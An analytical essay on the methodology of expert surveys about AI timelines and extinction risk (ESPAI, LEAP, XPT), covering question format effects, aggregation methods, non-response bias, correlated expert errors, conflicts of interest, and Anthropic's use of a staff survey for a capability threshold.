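The format of the answer can matter far more when the probability is small. Bouchard recounts an experiment, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. According to AI Impacts, one of the examples was a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

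The experiment shows that at least some people's answers about extinction depend almost entirely on how the organisers ask the question. It doesn't show that AI researchers would lower their estimates of AI risk by a similar factor, because neither account names AI as the cause of the extinction and Grace describes the participants only as "a group of respondents".

The organisers changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so we can't tell from these medians which change mattered. Either could influence the numbers people give. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible may well write 5. Someone who has just read about lightning strikes may feel that extinction should be even rarer.

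The tiny figure is not necessarily the more considered one. A chance of 1 in 15 million over nearly eighty years equals roughly one extinction every 1.2 billion years. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so the median answer in this format implies that humanity is about a thousand times safer than an ordinary mammal species, even though humanity also faces risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The 5% answer implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,500, which is alarming but harder to rule out.

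Grace thinks it unlikely that ESPAI's 5% is an artefact of the same kind. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number will type 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answer 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were attempts to express tiny numbers too. She adds that, as far as she knows, the institute's result has been found only once, and that even if others reproduced it, they would still have to show that the odds format was more reliable. If comparing extinction with other rare events led people to tiny numbers, she would expect researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI to give lower estimates, but they don't.

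Grace's argument about whole numbers addresses the worry that people have a tiny probability in mind and round it badly, but it doesn't help if they have no number in mind until someone asks. In the institute's experiment, the percentage format produced a median of 5%, so people can evidently arrive at that figure when asked for a percentage. Her point that researchers have thought hard about AI is stronger, but they may have spent that time on arguments for the danger and very little on the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes.

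She also points out that ESPAI's different questions about extinction or similar outcomes get similar answers. These questions vary the cause and the period, but none uses odds or comparison events. The agreement is slightly suspicious, because the versions limited to loss of control or to the next 100 years should have lower medians than the general question, and in 2023 neither did. Respondents seem to have reported a general level of worry without adjusting it much to the event described.

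AI Impacts could test this directly by assigning respondents to four groups that answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. One LEAP author says the institute is also testing wording and format within LEAP. The same author regards the problem of very small probabilities as separate from ordinary wording effects.

Researchers also look more or less worried depending on whether they estimate a probability or name a concern. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 43% of respondents said that AI causing a catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. In a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are consistent with ESPAI's 10% median, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance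 and still worry more about something she considers almost certain.

### The vote that became a probability

In LEAP's first results, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would vote in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid" and 28% that it had been slow. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any software engineer. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in November 2025, it described these predicted vote shares as the chances of each scenario, but they are not probabilities.

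*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, separates three questions that the institute had treated as one. The report's main text gave the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the chance that panellists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked what share of panellists would choose it. These questions have different correct answers unless the panel is certain to be unanimous and right.

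Suppose Greta thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects the panel to be easily impressed, while Hugo thinks it is three times as likely as she does but expects a more cautious panel. Both could predict the same vote share, so we can infer little about either person's beliefs from that number.

| | Greta | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 60% |
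| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 21.5% | 21.5% |

The expected share is 21.5% for both Greta (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%) and Hugo (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%). According to titotal, LEAP grades this question by squared error, so the expected share is the best answer for both of them. Anyone who reads that answer as a probability will think Greta is about twice as confident in rapid progress as she is, and Hugo less confident than he is.

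Bouchard, who first raised the problem, compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thinks a person who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But if answers are graded by squared error, that person's best answer is 51%. The institute's reading would therefore be correct for volcanoes, where experts can see what happened and will agree, but it fails for AI scenarios because the panel will probably be divided whatever happens.

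One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities, but agreed to add that they referred to the scenario that best matched events. The institute changed the wording after titotal took up the argument with it. By 2 December 2025, both the report and the announcement said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Correcting the description couldn't fix the answers already given. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave the chance of rapid progress while others gave the expected vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

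Ezra Karger, replying for the institute, argued that the organisers had to be able to grade the question later, and that the error didn't much affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, since this was one question out of 18, but notes that it was among the few about AI progress in general. titotal suggests asking each panellist directly how likely she thinks rapid progress is, and adding separate, gradable questions about the vote. This would take more of the panellists' time, but it would let the organisers tell Greta from Hugo.

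Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Since no scenario was slower, respondents might treat that much progress as the minimum. The report's author answered that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard's worry is reasonable, but the effect can't be measured with only one version of the question. The institute would have to give some panellists a scenario in which AI barely improves and see whether their answers changed.

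### Three ways to combine the answers

After collecting the answers, an organiser still has to combine them into one number. Cooke's method weights experts by their results on test questions, but most surveys of AI researchers weight everyone equally. Even with equal weights, there are several ways to combine the answers.

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or halfway between the middle two. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). For *n* people it multiplies these odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

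*O* = [∏ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)]^(1/*n*), and then *p* = *O*/(1 + *O*)

Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts. In the first pair, one person says 1% and the other says 10%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, which multiply to about 0.00112. The square root is 0.0335, and converting that back to a probability gives 3.2%. In the second pair, the lower forecast is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the same steps give 1.0%. The last two rows of the table add a third person who says 5%.

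| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 5%, 10% | 5.3% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 10% | 5.0% | 5% | 1.8% |

If the lowest of three forecasts drops tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the median stays the same and the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.3 percentage points, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. That sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good reason to be so confident, but not if she merely typed a small number. The choice of averaging rule can matter almost as much as the choice of question. For the two medians in the extinction experiment, 5% and 1 in 15 million, the arithmetic mean is about 2.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 17,000.

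The geometric mean of odds can't be used directly on ESPAI answers because many respondents give 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined result 0%, even if a thousand other people said 20%. A single 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur the result is undefined. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones first, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends heavily on the chosen cutoff.

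He found that the arithmetic mean of ESPAI's answers is about the same as the geometric mean of odds if every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%. He considers that a very strong correction, especially because the survey asks half its respondents for the dates at which the chance reaches 10% and 90%.

Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities works even worse. Among respondents who named a date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

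### How the headline date moved from 2047 to 2073

To calculate its headline dates, AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers to show how the probability rises over time. It then takes the arithmetic mean of the curves at each year and reports the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

The first step, fitting a curve to each person's answers, distorts some of them. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so usually can't match three answers exactly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. When he replaced them with curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

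Adamczewski's second change, from the mean to the median, has a larger effect. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%, and by 2080 at 10%, 60%, 95%, 98% and 100%. The mean rises from 28% to 73%, while the median rises from 5% to 95%. The median is lower in 2040 because it doesn't depend on how high the top two estimates are, and higher in 2080 because it doesn't depend on how low the bottom two are. The combined forecast therefore shows less uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether the analyst combines probabilities or dates.

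Finally, he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting the two questions equally because he considered them to be about the same thing. The table compares his result with the older method's result for each question. His recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
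|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the answers about occupations, because Adamczewski reports that the old and new methods give very similar 50% dates for each question separately. The effect of using the median is clearer in the 80% dates. His is 2103, which is earlier than the old method's 80% date for either question, even though he combined the two.

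No one can check today whether 2073 is more accurate than 2047, and both dates come from the same answers. Adamczewski defends pooling on practical grounds. If AI Impacts publishes two dates, readers will pick the one they like, and so far they have mostly picked the HLMI date. A purist could object that people whose answers differ by decades depending on the wording have no settled opinion to average. Adamczewski acknowledges this objection and replies that AI Impacts already averages over the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats, which also disagree. That is a fair reply, but a single pooled date hides how easily it changes, which is the main thing a reader should know about it.

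He would prefer to drop the single date and say that researchers put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He would also show how much they disagree. The middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The 95% confidence interval in AI Impacts' own charts shows only how precisely the survey estimates the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

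### Results that survive a change of wording

Some results hold for every version of the ESPAI questions. In 2023 the median respondent thought full automation within ten years was less likely than not, whether the question was about tasks or occupations and whether it asked for a date or a probability. The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL have also both moved earlier. According to AI Impacts, the expected time to human-level performance fell by between one and five decades from 2022 to 2023, depending on the question. In the following round, the HLMI date moved another five years earlier and the FAOL date moved 18 years earlier. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, so these changes reflect a real shift in researchers' expectations.

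Respondents also disagree widely. For the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. For the number of years until full automation of labor (FAOL) is as likely as not, the middle 70% ranged from 20 to 200. Rewording the question shifts both ends of these ranges, but they remain far apart.

The year in which full automation becomes as likely as not depends too much on the question's wording to be reliable. A reader who sees 2042 in a headline should check whether the question was about tasks or occupations before planning around it. The institute can still grade LEAP's 23% as a prediction of a vote, but the figure can't be treated as a probability of rapid progress.

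ESPAI's medians for extinction or disempowerment have stayed at 5% or 10% through several changes to the cause and period in the question, but nobody seems to have asked AI researchers to answer in the odds format that drastically lowered estimates elsewhere. Until someone does, ESPAI is fairly good evidence that many researchers think the danger is real, and weak evidence that they think the chance is specifically 1 in 20.

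Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the figures themselves, as long as everyone answered the same question. In the XPT, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, so a difference in wording can't explain why one figure is about eight times the other. But both figures might have been much lower in another format. If the participants were even a fraction as sensitive to format as the people in the extinction experiment, the choice of format would have mattered more than the choice between specialists and superforecasters.

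## Whether the experts are representative, independent and disinterested

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading answer if the organisers ask the wrong people or the right people don't reply. AI Impacts chooses people for ESPAI from publication lists. For the 2024 round it wrote to 19,874 email addresses. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

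Choosing experts from a publication list leaves the organisers little room to pick people whose views they like, but it misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from. AI Impacts invites a doctoral student with one paper on image recognition but may miss an engineer who has spent six months with an unreleased model.

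LEAP's organisers invite the panel's members and aim for a mix of professions. This brings in economists and policy specialists, whom ESPAI doesn't reach, and some laboratory staff. According to Murphy and colleagues, 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began. But the panel's makeup depends on whom the organisers consider an expert, and on who is willing to fill in a survey every month for three years.

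Other researchers interview laboratory staff directly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Palisade Research, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them by the autumn of 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety teams are over-represented. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative.

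How much representativeness matters depends on how the estimates will be used. A journalist who wants to know what AI researchers think needs a sample that resembles them, and ESPAI is by far the best of these studies for that purpose. But a government that wants the most accurate estimate has no reason to prefer a representative sample, and a small panel of unusually well-informed people might serve it better.

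### Who replies

ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts considers the 2023 rate normal or rather good for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, was about 50% larger than ESPAI's 2023 round, but only 4% of those invited responded.

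Some medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60%. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. Low response rates in other surveys don't rebut this argument, since all of the surveys could have the same problem.

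So many people didn't reply to ESPAI that the replies alone can't rule out any value for the whole field's median. Experts who refuse to give a number create the same problem. Using ESPAI's medians to represent the field therefore requires evidence that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares random samples of 369 people who replied to the 2023 survey and 589 who didn't, using public information on their jobs, citations, gender and region. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

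These differences are large, but most don't seem to affect the answers much. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among both industry and academic respondents. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for Europeans and North Americans, and expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. If more researchers from Asia had replied, the survey's results would have been slightly more alarming.

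Seniority makes some difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, compared with 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field. But people with more than 10,000 citations answered much like the whole sample.

The critics want to know whether worried people are more likely to reply, which jobs and citations measure only indirectly. AI Impacts has two better pieces of evidence. In 2022 it sent invitations under several names and logos, some belonging to organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and the response rates showed no clear pattern. The median also stayed at 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and who therefore had little reason to take part out of concern.

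That unchanged median is weaker evidence about people who skipped the survey because they find talk of AI risk silly. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that people who avoid the survey because of their opinions could be about 10% of non-respondents.

The paper's figures conflict for people who have thought a lot about the subject. In one table, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In another, the median for both groups is 5% on what appears to be the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. The first table also fits badly with the survey's overall result, that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The first table probably contains a mistake, so it is not good evidence that thinking about AI makes people worried.

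How strong would the selection have to be to change the results? Suppose people who hold a certain view are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't. If a share *s* of respondents holds the view, then the share of all researchers who hold it is

*p* = *s*/[*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)]

In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If researchers with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as others, they would make up less than half of all researchers, and the true median would be below 5%. A factor of 1.4 is conceivable, since the response rates of academic and industry researchers differed by more than that, though workplaces, unlike opinions about AI, affect people's spare time and the rules they face about surveys.

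Broader conclusions are harder to overturn. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply (*k* = 2), the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would correspond to 23% of all researchers. The share would still be 17% if they were three times as likely to reply (*k* = 3), which seems a large difference for an invitation that doesn't mention risk.

The same calculation weakens comparisons between years. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, while the response rate fell by a third. If worried researchers' response rate had risen by just 20% relative to everyone else's, that alone would explain the increase.

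Grace suggests paying a random group of invited people far more than $50 and comparing their answers with the others', which would help show whether people who reply because of the money have different opinions. AI Impacts came close to running a similar test in 2023, when it offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. That helped the response rate but lost a chance to compare the opinions of people who reply with and without payment.

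### How many experts a panel is worth

A large survey can represent its field perfectly and still be wrong if the whole field makes the same mistake. Adding more experts to a panel helps less when their errors are closely correlated.

Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error has variance σ² and averages zero over many questions, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average is then

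(1/*n*²)[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

If the experts were independent, the average of *m* of them would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

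| Correlation between errors | 5 experts are worth | 20 experts are worth | 300 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, expanding a panel from 20 experts to 300 adds the equivalent of about a tenth of one independent expert. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 738 respondents AI Impacts lists for ESPAI in 2022 are equivalent to 9.9 independent experts, and the 2,778 it lists for 2023 are equivalent to 10.0. The larger survey measures researchers' opinions more precisely, but those opinions are hardly any more likely to be close to the truth.

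An organiser can't read *r* off the answers. Think of each expert's error as the sum of a part that everyone shares, *c*, and a personal part, *u*. Then

*r* = Var(*c*)/[Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)]

The spread of experts' answers measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose their dates for a milestone typically differ from the group's average by ten years. If their shared error is also typically ten years, the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5. If the shared error is typically twenty years, *r* is 0.8. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the survey results until the milestone arrived.

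Wide disagreement among experts is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard mathematics problems) by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. People who disagree that much aren't copying one another, but they could still all have misjudged how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and one person's high estimate wouldn't cancel out that shared error.

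METR's trial with programmers provides an example of a shared error. The average predictions of the economists and the machine-learning experts differed by one percentage point, and both were wrong by nearly sixty.

Experts across AI read much of the same material, which must make their estimates more correlated. Researchers follow the same benchmarks, and many forecasters extend the same few trend lines, including METR's. Colleagues at one company see the same internal results and hear the same arguments. Many people who work on AI risk also know one another, attend the same events and depend on a few funders, so their agreement may partly reflect shared discussions rather than independent judgments.

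Discussion spreads good information, which reduces everyone's error, but it also spreads the mistakes of the most persuasive people. If discussion raises the correlation between panelists' errors from 0.3 to 0.6 in a Delphi panel of twenty, the panel becomes more accurate only if each person's error variance falls by nearly half.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *r* for AI forecasts. An organiser would need the same people's answers to many questions with known results, to calculate how often two people miss in the same direction and by how much. The resolved XPT questions provide some of this data, but the ones about AI are too closely linked to tell us much. LEAP will have much better data after a few years, if its members keep answering.

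Until then, adding people who are likely to make different mistakes is probably more useful than adding more people of the same kind. Suppose ten AI researchers have errors with a correlation of 0.5, which makes them worth 1.8 independent experts. Adding ten more AI researchers raises this to only 1.9. Adding ten equally accurate economists instead raises it to 2.7, if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but only 0.2 with the AI researchers'. If the economists were much less accurate, this advantage would shrink or disappear.

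### What the experts stand to gain or lose

Experts who share an interest can also err in the same direction. An employee who owns shares in an AI company gains if investors believe that AI will soon do most office work, which gives her a reason to expect fast progress. It is less clear whether she gains from high estimates of danger, which may bring regulation that costs the company money but also advertise how powerful its product is. When Palisade's interviewers raised the subject of marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

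People outside the companies have interests too. A professor whose methods would become obsolete if large language models kept improving may prefer to think the models will soon stall. AI safety researchers depend on grants from people who take the danger seriously. ESPAI's 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents, to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts slanted the survey on purpose, but a weaker one to the suggestion that funders and organisers with similar concerns will tend to think of similar questions.

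Public commitments may influence experts more than money does. Someone who has resigned over a danger, or told a newspaper that it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, would be embarrassed to lower their estimate. Someone who stays at a company despite believing its work is dangerous also needs to justify staying. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, by contrast, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

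People also choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe. If someone moves into AI safety because she thinks the risk is 20%, her salary isn't evidence against that belief, since the belief came first. But a survey of her new field will find more worry than a survey of equally well-informed people would have found before they chose their careers. The reverse can happen in AI research as a whole. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

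The XPT's results for different specialists fit this account. The 15 people who worked on existential risk in general gave a median estimate of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100, according to Grace and colleagues. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 2% among specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks. Self-selection would explain why the people who work on human extinction gave the highest figure, but so would superior knowledge, and with so few people the order could be due to chance.

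In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for signs of self-interest in 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, some dating from the 1950s. The theory known as the Maes–Garreau law is that people predict wonderful technologies for just before the end of their own lives, so that they will live to benefit. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no sign of this. However, more than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

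A date 20 years away suits a predictor because it is near enough to attract attention and funding but far enough away that the predictor won't soon have to explain a miss. ESPAI has not consistently followed that pattern. Its 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the predicted year became much earlier instead of later.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and people often cite this as evidence that expertise in AI is worthless for forecasting. In 2016 Grace found a spreadsheet error behind the comparison, so the study is poor support for that claim. The study also relied on published predictions, which probably leave out many people who expect nothing remarkable.

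Comparing industry and academic respondents might show whether working for a company changes people's estimates. In ESPAI the two groups differ only slightly. Both gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, and their medians for extremely good outcomes were 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. But "industry" covers everyone from bank analysts to chip designers, and ESPAI probably misses the staff whose shares would gain most from rapid AI progress.

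Field and colleagues found that the university researchers they interviewed were more sceptical than the staff of leading laboratories that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. The laboratory staff had money at stake, but they also knew about systems that the university researchers had never seen, and either could explain the difference. A study could separate the two explanations by following people who change jobs. Money would be the likelier cause if someone's forecasts became more cautious as soon as she sold her shares, and information would be likelier if her forecasts became less accurate once she lost access to internal models.

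The chief executives of AI companies have the largest stakes, and Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than they do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. The two are hard to compare, because Amodei was saying how soon something could happen, while the panel was giving a central estimate of something much less dramatic.

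Salesmanship may not explain the whole gap between the executives and LEAP's panel. The panel has already greatly underestimated AI performance on at least one test of programming ability, so the executives may be closer to the truth on some questions. But executives choose when to speak, and nobody scores their predictions. If an executive answered LEAP's questions every month under the same scoring rule as everyone else, people could judge much better whether to discount what she says in interviews.

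### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

Anthropic has used its own staff's judgments to make a decision about safety. Under its policy in early 2026, the company had to apply stricter safeguards if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It had tested for this with sets of research tasks, but by February 2026 its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of them that they could no longer rule this out. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

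The question was whether Anthropic could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months by improving the tools and software around it. According to the card's summary, none of the 16 respondents thought so. But five had first answered that such a replacement was already possible or likely with better tools. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

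Checking surprising answers is good practice, and Morgan and others recommend discussing with experts what a question means, but the card describes no similar conversation with the 11 who said no. Suppose a company surveys 100 employees, 30 of whom think the threshold has been reached, and one in five people on each side misunderstands the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 24 of the 30 say yes, and so do 14 of the other 70. If the company questions only those 38 people and corrects their mistakes, it will report 24 instead of 30. Everyone has been honest, but the six who wrongly said no never get the chance to correct themselves.

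The employees also weren't disinterested. A yes would have meant more work and possibly delay for their employer, which was also asking them to reconsider. They may have felt no pressure, but nobody outside the company can tell. Sixteen colleagues who use the same model and discuss it with one another also provide far less information than 16 independent experts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.9 independent experts.

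The survey for Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, shows how much the follow-up matters. One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the previous time, but it didn't hold one. The published results therefore appear to rise from none of 16 after the earlier follow-up to five of 18, although the initial answers were five of 16 and five of 18.

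Outsiders have reason to be as wary of such surveys as METR was of the staff's estimates of their own productivity. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic had used the model for research in February 2026, so excluding everyone with a stake would have excluded almost everyone with the experience to answer Anthropic's question.

Anthropic could keep the experienced respondents and still reduce the problems. An outside organisation could run the survey, keep respondents' names from management, and ask everyone the same follow-up questions, whatever they had answered. It could also define the threshold by specific tasks that a new researcher would do in her first months, and ask employees to predict which ones the model will complete. Anthropic would then know within a few months whose judgment to trust about the next model.

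## How quickly estimates go out of date

Anthropic surveyed its staff about one model in February 2026 and needed a new survey for the next model two months later. Larger surveys take much longer to run and publish, so AI may have changed a good deal before anyone reads the results. Someone using an old estimate needs to know how much experts' estimates have changed since then, and whether they changed because the experts learned something.

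### Four dates for the same milestone

ESPAI has asked AI researchers four times when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Portfolio lists the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Publication venues sampled | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

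The 2022 survey's date for HLMI is 2059 in Portfolio's list and 2060 in the review by Sarma and colleagues. Either way, the date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved about 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months. No directly comparable survey fills the gap between 2016 and 2022. *2022 expert survey on progress in AI* mentions a 2019 survey by Zhang and others, but that survey used a different definition of HLMI.

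According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were the same as in 2016 and 2022, so new wording can't explain the change in forecasts. Researchers may have seen new evidence, AI Impacts may have reached different researchers, or the earlier forecasts may have been badly calibrated.

The obvious explanation for the large move in 2023 is new evidence, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. But the HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though researchers saw a lot of progress in those years too. Their other opinions did change in that period. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%.

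The sample also expanded from two venues to six just when the date moved most. If respondents from the four new venues expected faster progress than those from the original two, the date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

The differences between groups of respondents don't seem large enough to explain the whole change. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia and other respondents differed by about 11 years, so the date would have moved by only that much even if AI Impacts had gone from surveying nobody in the first group to surveying only that group. Other differences between the venues could have added to the change. A change of venues can't explain the five-year move in 2024, because AI Impacts used the same six, though a smaller share of the people it invited replied.

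Bad calibration is harder to identify, since one large revision doesn't show that a forecaster's earlier estimate was unreasonable. But if she expects progress to be slower than it is, she will tend to be surprised in the same direction repeatedly.

### Whether the changes were predictable

If a forecaster thinks next year's evidence will probably persuade her to raise her estimate by ten points, and sees no comparable chance of lowering it, she should raise it now. For the same reason, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could not expect large changes in their estimates. A forecaster's probability that HLMI will arrive by 2061 can change a lot from year to year, but on average the rises and falls should cancel out.

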